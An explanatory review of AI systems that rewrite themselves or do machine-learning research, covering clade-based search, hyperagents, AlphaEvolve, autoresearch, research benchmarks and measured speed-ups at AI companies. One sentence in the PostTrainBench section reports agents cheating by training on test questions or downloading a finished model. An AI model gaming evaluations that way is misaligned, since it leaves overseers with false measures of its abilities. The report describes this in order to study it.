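### Scores and descendants

If the assumption were right, the agents with the highest scores should have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by examining the family trees that such systems produce. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as

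CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where U is the score on the test tasks and a′ ranges over everything in agent a's clade when the search ends. An agent has a high CMP if the search is likely to find a very good agent somewhere in its clade, even if its own score is low.

For each agent in a finished tree, the researchers compared the score that had guided the search with the best score among its descendants. In DGM and in SICA, another self-rewriting agent, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 on two sets of programming tasks. At best, an agent's score accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

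The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) guides its search by pooling the results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 9 and 10. Agent B passes 10, and its children pass 13 and 14. A search guided by individual scores ranks A higher, at 60% to 50%. HGM ranks B higher because B's clade (B and its children) passed 37 of 60 tests, while A's passed 31. This estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on one set of tasks and at 0.63 on the other. These figures exclude the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would have made the prediction partly circular.

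The weak correlations for individual scores are evidence against the assumption behind DGM, but they do not directly measure skill at improving. A single agent's score is noisy, which lowers the correlation, and pooling a family's results reduces the noise. Descendants also inherit their ancestor's code, so an agent may have successful descendants because its code is a good starting point rather than because it is good at rewriting code. To separate these two explanations, different agents would have to rewrite the same code.

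Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes, among other things, that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests can be repeated, and that only the final agent's score matters. These assumptions remove much of the original difficulty, and HGM only estimates CMP.

HGM and DGM start with the same agent and use 800 test runs each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the agent's score from 40% to 56.7% in 517 CPU-hours, while DGM reached 53.3% in 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score of HGM's agent rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Its score on unseen tasks from a related benchmark also rose, from 34.8% to 40.1%.

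*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept HGM's search and gave the rewriting step more evidence. An agent can compare its own failures on two tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. With a fixed model of 35 billion parameters, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, which shows how much a harness can add to a model's performance. However, the researchers, rather than the agents, changed the rewriting procedure.

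### Hyperagents

Outside programming, DGM's assumption looks much weaker. Learning to write better poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improver something the system can rewrite directly. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as judging a paper, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. The meta agent receives the code, earlier results and the number of rounds left, and chooses what to change. The system keeps DGM's archive and its method of choosing parents.

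The researchers started with very simple agents and ran 100 rounds of search on two tasks together. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot practised walking during the search, but in the final test the agents had to write a reward that would make it raise its body as high as possible. Agents from most runs wrote rewards that made it jump, whereas DGM's often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

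| Median test score over five runs | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent throughout | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents roughly matched a version of DGM whose improver people had customized by hand, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, it also made gains similar to DGM's.

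To measure the meta agent separately, the researchers defined improvement@k. A meta agent gets k rounds to rewrite a task agent, and stays frozen while it does so. Its result is the gain in test score:

imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of the starting task agent

Another experiment used a task that was not in the earlier runs, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots were given 50 rounds on this task. The experiment was then repeated with only one of their two parts transferred and the other in its original version.

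| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The first and third rows amount to a matched-improver test, since both meta agents start with the same task agent and have the same number of rounds. This is the best evidence so far that a program of this kind has made itself a better improver. The results also separate skill at performing tasks from skill at improving agents, because the transferred task agent helped little even though it was much better than the original at its own tasks.

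The meta agent had changed in ways that would help with almost any task. It had written code to track scores across generations and had begun to keep notes on what it had tried. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining the two.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't grade. If, for example, correcting the format alone would have raised the score to 0.5, then most of the 0.62 would come from finding one fault that the original meta agent usually missed in 50 rounds. The new meta agent would still be the better improver, but the result would be weak evidence of what it could do with a task agent that already worked. The test also gave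 the meta agents the same number of rounds, not the same amount of computation, and a meta agent that reads long notes may use more computation per round.

A longer experiment suggests that the transferred agents mainly had a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also paired a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a good human-designed grader. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. It is unclear how much of this gain required the better improver without the original meta agent's result from the same starting point.

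Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. The language model was frozen, and the tasks and evaluation were fixed, as was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything its fixed tests can distinguish. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators therefore evolve together with the agents.

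### AIDE²

The original meta agent in Hyperagents was deliberately simple. A harder test is whether a discovered improver can beat one that experts have refined for years. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* with AIDE², which rewrites an agent that optimizes code.

In AIDE², an inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or finding a faster heuristic for a scheduling problem. It has a fixed dollar budget and sees only a public score. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if it does better on hidden data. The outer agent was AIDE-human, a commercial research agent that the company Weco had developed over two years. It stayed the same throughout the main run, so the improver was fixed. The paper still describes the loop as recursive because each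 accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system accepted seven. The average score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so luck seems to matter a lot. The final agent also matched or beat AIDE-human on four outside benchmarks. One of them, improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, was unlike any task used for selection.

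Many of the changes concerned how the agent used its budget. The first version always worked on its best solution so far and sent the model its full history at every step. The final version switched between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and sent a short summary instead. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so it could make more attempts within its budget. Other changes had no effect. One was a rule for avoiding solutions that had scored well by luck. The researchers replayed it over the later runs and found that it had never altered a choice.

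Srikanth and colleagues next ran the matched-improver test, which they call the ignition test. They compared AIDE-47, the best agent from the first half of the run, with AIDE-human in the role of outer agent. Both started with the same inner agent to rewrite and had 50 steps in each of three runs. The two finished almost level. AIDE-47 came close to its final performance after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out chance, and more would have been too expensive. The test does show that a machine-written agent can take over the outer role without obviously doing worse.

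### The cost of checking a rewrite

The ignition test was expensive because each proposed agent has to attempt many tasks before anyone knows whether it is better. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) found that writing a new version of a coding agent cost $0.12, while testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00. Testing made up 98% of the total, so free rewriting would make a run only 2% cheaper if nothing else changed. A better improver could save much more by needing fewer versions.

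SIFT has a language model compare the code of two agents and pick the one that looks better. Ten such comparisons cost $0.44, and SIFT then tests the most promising agents. It reached 35.1% on the Polyglot coding benchmark after 30 rewrites, compared with 30.7% after 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), and three more SIFT runs each scored at least 32.0%. SIFT also used a newer model than DGM to write the changes, so its better search may not explain all of the difference.

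*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that runs no test tasks during the search. In each generation, the agent looks for weaknesses in its own code and writes seven modified copies. It then reads all seven and combines the changes it judges compatible into one new version. Simple automatic checks confirm that the program runs and its tools work.

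The researchers compared it with DGM and HGM, starting all three from the same agent and using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM chose agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder software-engineering benchmark. The search did not use the other two benchmarks.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
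| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks they had used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere, so much of their progress was apparently specific to those tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, their gains carried over somewhat better, though still less well than ELITE's. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

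One of ELITE's runs also shows that such gains may depend little on recursion. The original agent wrote seven modified copies of itself in the first successful generation, and six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The version that combined them scored 81.7%, and four more accepted rewrites raised the score to 86.7%. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore came from the first rewrite, before any improved agent had rewritten anything. A simple baseline that rewrites the original agent a few times and keeps the best version might score nearly as well as these loops on the benchmark used for selection.

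*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Agentless as a simple baseline that gets competitive results without self-modification. Agentless follows a fixed procedure of locating a fault, writing a repair and checking it. A self-rewriting agent that starts from a weak harness may spend much of its run rediscovering what engineers already know.

### Applying the matched-improver test

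Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing updated and frozen agents on new tasks under matched conditions. The matched-improver test applies the same idea to an agent's skill at rewriting, but few of these systems have been tested this way.

| System | What it can rewrite | Old and new improver from the same start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | Not tested | |
| Gödel machine | All of its code | Never built | |
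| STOP | A short improver program | Yes, on five new tasks | New one better on all five, possibly with more model calls |
| DGM | A coding agent | Not tested | A changing improver beat a frozen one over whole runs |
| HGM | A coding agent | Not tested | Scores predicted descendants' success poorly |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Yes, 50 rounds each | Gains of 0.62 and 0.00, from a starting agent with faulty output |
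| AIDE² | A research agent | Yes, three runs each | 0.780 and 0.782, inconclusive |
| ELITE | A coding agent | Not tested | |

The new improver clearly outperformed the old one in STOP and Hyperagents, where the old one was a short program or a very simple agent. The two tied in AIDE², where the old one had been engineered over two years. A possible explanation is that language models can easily supply standard techniques, such as keeping notes or searching more widely, but have more trouble going beyond them. Three systems are too few to establish this pattern, and their tasks and models also differed.

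The results also suggest that performing tasks and improving agents are partly separate skills. In HGM's study, agents' scores had only a weak positive correlation with their descendants' success. In Hyperagents, a better task agent brought little benefit without the better meta agent. AIDE-47 did better than AIDE-human at optimizing the weather model but showed no clear advantage in rewriting agents.

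People can also improve the improver. HGM and DGM use different search procedures, both designed by people, and comparing them is a matched-improver test. HGM solved only two more of the 60 tasks than DGM, but it used less than half the CPU time.

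## AI agents that do machine-learning research

Self-rewriting agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine change the code around a language model but not the model itself. Other agents work on how models are trained. If one of them finds a way to train a model faster or better, the next model benefits and can take over the search for further improvements. The published results so far are mostly faster code and better settings for methods that people invented, and people have usually chosen what the agents work on.

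### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program and uses evolutionary search to decide which ones to build on (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate program and returns its score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
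3. A language model replies with edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with quick tests and drop programs that do badly before the slower ones.
5. Promising programs go into the archive with their scores, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of suggestions from its language model and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions, and does better with a better model. A new Gemini model can therefore make AlphaEvolve a better improver without any change to the search procedure. The model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate archive. People still write the evaluator, which must be automated, so AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require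 manual experiments.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its computing systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A kernel (a small program for one operation on an AI chip) used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
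| A kernel for attention, used when running a transformer | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips | Fewer bits, though another design tool also caught the redundancy |

The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found is a formula of a few lines. A machine with free memory but no free processor time can't accept another job, so the formula favors machines where a job would use up both resources evenly. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules on a simulator, and the best one did as well on the real machines as the simulator had predicted.

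Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design TPUs. It had also found better rules for what a cache should discard, in two days instead of months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Klarna's gain is far larger than Google's 1%, perhaps because Google's specialists had already spent years on their own training code.

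### Why a 23% speed-up saved 1%

If a kernel takes up a share f of training time and becomes s times as fast, the share of total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time, so a total saving of 1% means that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. In a 100-day run, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after. Even if it took no time at all, the run would still last almost 95 days.

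Savings like this one add up slowly. Halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, and only about five of those could come from this kernel. The rest would have to come from other parts of the training process, each of which also takes up a small share of the total time.

Gemini models ran the search that sped up Gemini's training, so the feedback loop exists. But cutting training time by 1% does not make the model more intelligent. If Google spent the saving on longer training, the next model would get about 1% more computing power, which would make it very slightly better at finding further savings.

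The saving in labour was larger. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did in days what took engineers several months, although Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the human effort at weeks. Either way, the engineers had time for other work, which could speed up research more than the 1% saving.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. It has three main files. The first, which the agent is not allowed to change, prepares the data and measures the result. The second contains the model and its training procedure in about 630 lines of code, which the agent can edit. The third holds instructions that a person writes in plain English. In the published version, the agent makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes, and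 keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better.

Karpathy left an agent running for two days on nanochat, his code for training small language models. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them all to a model twice as deep. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent was improving a far smaller model than the one it ran on, so the system was not yet improving itself.

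Most of the changes were tuning, including different initial weights, adjustments to attention, new settings for the AdamW optimizer, and regularization (a restraint on overfitting) where it had been missing. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes a separate run that kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, among them a smaller batch size, higher learning rates and shorter attention windows. People had already invented all of these controls, and the agent found better settings for them.

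Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good architectures and settings that companies have used for years. He replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. But he has also acknowledged that, without more specific instructions, the agent seems to fall back on something like tuning. To find out how much the language model adds, researchers could give an ordinary tuning program the same starting code and the same number of runs. When Li and Talwalkar ran that kind of test on architecture search, random search did surprisingly well.

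Some of the gains may also be luck. In one run, the agent kept a change that only replaced the random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting weights. A loop that keeps every new record will accept some changes that scored better by chance. But luck on a small model should not carry over to a model twice as deep, so the 11% is good evidence that many of the 20 changes helped.

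### How much shallow ideas can achieve

Tuning accounts for a large part of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The optimizer Muon first appeared in this competition.

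METR (2026) used Claude Code to help sort the records by how original the idea was. A shallow record might come from lowering one setting or installing a newer software library. A moderate one requires an expert to adapt a known method, and a deep one requires a new idea. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times as fast, while deep records contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and ideas invented for the competition contributed a factor of 1.6.

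Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. Two of these records came from faster code for particular operations, one from a better training schedule, and one from changes to the connections between layers and to how the GPUs share work. METR rated none of the four as deep. One of the agents, Station, also found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which none of the human entrants had noticed.

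This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR found that the four looked much like recent human records chosen at random. Nobody published how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people guided them. More recent agents may do better. In *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, CLS (2026) reported in June that a single system had set the best results on nanochat, the speedrun and kernel-writing tests without being specially adapted to any of them.

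A loop could therefore make a lot of progress by working through known ideas faster than people do, until it runs out of good ones. But METR points to a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. An agent that tests everything on tiny models for a few minutes could easily discard such an idea.

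### Benchmarks of research ability

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is the best-known comparison of AI agents with human researchers. It gave both the same machine-learning engineering problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick gains and then stalled, while people kept improving. Today's models are far stronger, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a research score means little without a time limit.

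PostTrainBench, a benchmark from early 2026, gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to train a base model to do well on a chosen test. The best agent in the original paper averaged 23%, compared with 51% for versions that companies had trained from the same base models. This human baseline is demanding because the companies had large teams and much more computing power. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

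OpenAI has built its own suite of tests from real AI research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model family released in July, reports a combined score called the RSI Index, short for recursive self-improvement. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna is the smallest.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
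| Debugging research systems | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing kernels | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.7 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four listed tests but slightly better on the index, so either debugging counts for much more than the other tests or the index includes unlisted tests. The 16-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol could therefore come largely from better debugging. OpenAI gives no human scores or time limits for these tests, and PostTrainBench Lite is a different version of the public benchmark, so Sol's 50.3% does not mean that it has matched the companies' 51%.

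The NanoGPT test comes closest to testing whether an agent can change the learning algorithm itself, assuming it follows the rules of the public speedrun, which let entrants replace the optimizer or redesign the network. Its scores are also by far the lowest. But entrants can also save time by tuning, so even a high score would not show that a model had invented anything. DiscoGen tests this ability more directly, because its agents write reinforcement-learning algorithms.

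Sol has also completed a whole task of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, from a fairly vague prompt. The prompt left many decisions about the training to Sol, so the work involved more than tuning a given recipe. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

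### Carrying out research and choosing it

Most of these tests measure execution, which covers writing code, finding bugs, running experiments and tuning settings. In each case, someone other than the agent has decided what is worth improving and how to measure it. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions and chose the score, and AlphaEvolve's engineers write the evaluator. When Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it beat the best known solution on about 20% of them. But outside mathematicians had suggested most of the problems where it succeeded and had advised on how to set them up.

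In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay arguing that AI is already far along in execution and that the bottleneck is now choosing which problems matter. They divide this bottleneck into checking whether an answer is right, which is easier in some fields than in others, and deciding what deserves to be checked, which a better verifier does not help with. The study that Salvaggio describes, in which agents managed the engineering but chose poor hypotheses, gives more direct evidence.

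This weakness matters more when experiments take more compute. Autoresearch needed about 35 experiments for every change it kept. With five-minute runs, these take about three hours, so an agent can make progress with mediocre ideas. If each experiment took 16,000 GPU-hours, as each of Khatri and colleagues' test runs did, 35 would take 560,000 GPU-hours, and good judgement about what to try would matter much more. Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models and moving only the most promising ideas up to larger ones.

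Newer evidence suggests that models need less direction than they used to. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects cases in which non-experts gave a model a very general request. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Another Anthropic employee, who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model.

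In these cases the model chose the approach, which is a large part of what researchers do. But a person still chose the problem, and METR notes that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into selecting the problem, training the model and checking the result. Mathematicians also already know that solving a famous conjecture would be important, while researchers trying to improve AI training have no similar list of important problems and have to guess which of many vague ideas will still help at a larger scale.

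### Have discoveries in algorithms accelerated?

If agents were already greatly speeding up research on algorithms, public records should be falling faster. METR looked for such a change in data up to early August 2026 and found very different patterns across three areas.

Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5, at least 18 of them found by AI. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR considers this harder to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but this count is a poor measure of their value.

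METR saw no clear acceleration in optimization, where it followed seven series.

| Series | Recent progress | Known AI contribution |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% | The latest accepted record |
| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 Elo points a year, as before | One 0.6% speed-up |
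| Gurobi (optimization software) | 0.6% faster in 2025, after 13.1% in 2024 | None reported |
| MIPLIB (a library of optimization problems) | No rise in the rate of better solutions | None reported |
| Hutter Prize (text compression) | No new record since October 2023 | None reported |
| Limit on how fast matrix multiplication can get for very large matrices | Tiny improvements since 2010 | None |

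Only the two speedruns involve training neural networks, so the study provides much more evidence about algorithms in general than about AI research. Some of the series also change too rarely to show a recent acceleration. The NanoGPT records did start to come more regularly in late 2025, and METR thinks entrants may have used AI without reporting it.

METR still finds the result puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If progress takes so few resources, records should be falling everywhere. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on finding security flaws than on such problems. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing those flaws.

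How these discoveries are counted may also matter. A large program can contain hundreds of separate flaws, and even minor ones count, so doubling the search effort can nearly double the count. An optimization result counts only if it beats every earlier attempt, and each record makes the next one harder to set. The same increase in research effort would therefore show up much more clearly in the security figures.

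Companies also have good reasons to keep better training methods secret, and they do not give the public access to all of their models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help develop leading language models, including the software for training them. Outside researchers who enter these competitions may have weaker AI help than the companies' own staff.

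## How much AI has sped up AI development

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their internal records, which can provide evidence that public competitions cannot. Most of the figures measure how much the companies' staff use AI. The closest measures of the pace of progress are OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text and an outside assessment of Anthropic.

### Code written by AI

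Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

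The share of code written by AI doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up development. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI now does 80% of that work. If checking the result took no time, this would free 32% of their week and let them do about 1.5 times as much. Checking does take time, so the gain would be smaller. AI may also write more lines than a person would for the same job, in which case its share of the code overstates its share of the work.

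Merged code meets a higher standard than code that only passes tests, because somebody has accepted it. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. However, when code takes less effort to write, engineers also write things that were not worth the effort before, so eight times as much code is less than eight times as valuable. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it still implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

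The speedup from writing more code depends on how much code matters to the work. In a simple model, output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power equal to its weight. If code has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code would double output (8^(1/3) = 2), with other work unchanged. With a weight of one-fifth, output would rise by a factor of about 1.5.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures. This comparison comes closer to a matched-improver test, because it tests models on a task that AI researchers do. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that Google was already using to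 train Gemini by 23%.

### Self-reports and trials

Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thought so large a gain very unlikely.

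METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers' mistaken estimates are still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

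In follow-up results that METR published in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out a zero effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers withheld tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. This problem makes such trials harder to run as AI gets more useful.

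### OpenAI's use of coding agents

In late March 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to the investor Tunguz. By mid-August, the figure had risen about 40-fold to more than $600, Fortune (2026) reported. One researcher in ten used over $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day by November. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values this use at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so the company's actual costs are probably lower.

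This growth cannot last long. If $7,000 a day doubled every month for a year, it would reach almost $29 million a day for one researcher. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the listed price, the company could afford only a few more doublings.

OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time. An agent that gets stuck overnight adds as many hours as one that spends the night solving the problem.

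The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power by then, which The Rundown AI notes makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

By November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs OpenAI's models. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

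### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of progress inside an AI company. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

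METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

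*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by an online commentator, replots METR's data. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. The post also fits lines that allow for a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's new and larger class of models, followed by a change of pace.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
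| METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay before the pace changes | 1.69 times |

METR suggests that the figure with all developers' models may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

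The unreleased models strongly affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could reasonably be described as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that description much less plausible, and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A jump combined with a smaller acceleration still fits the data well.

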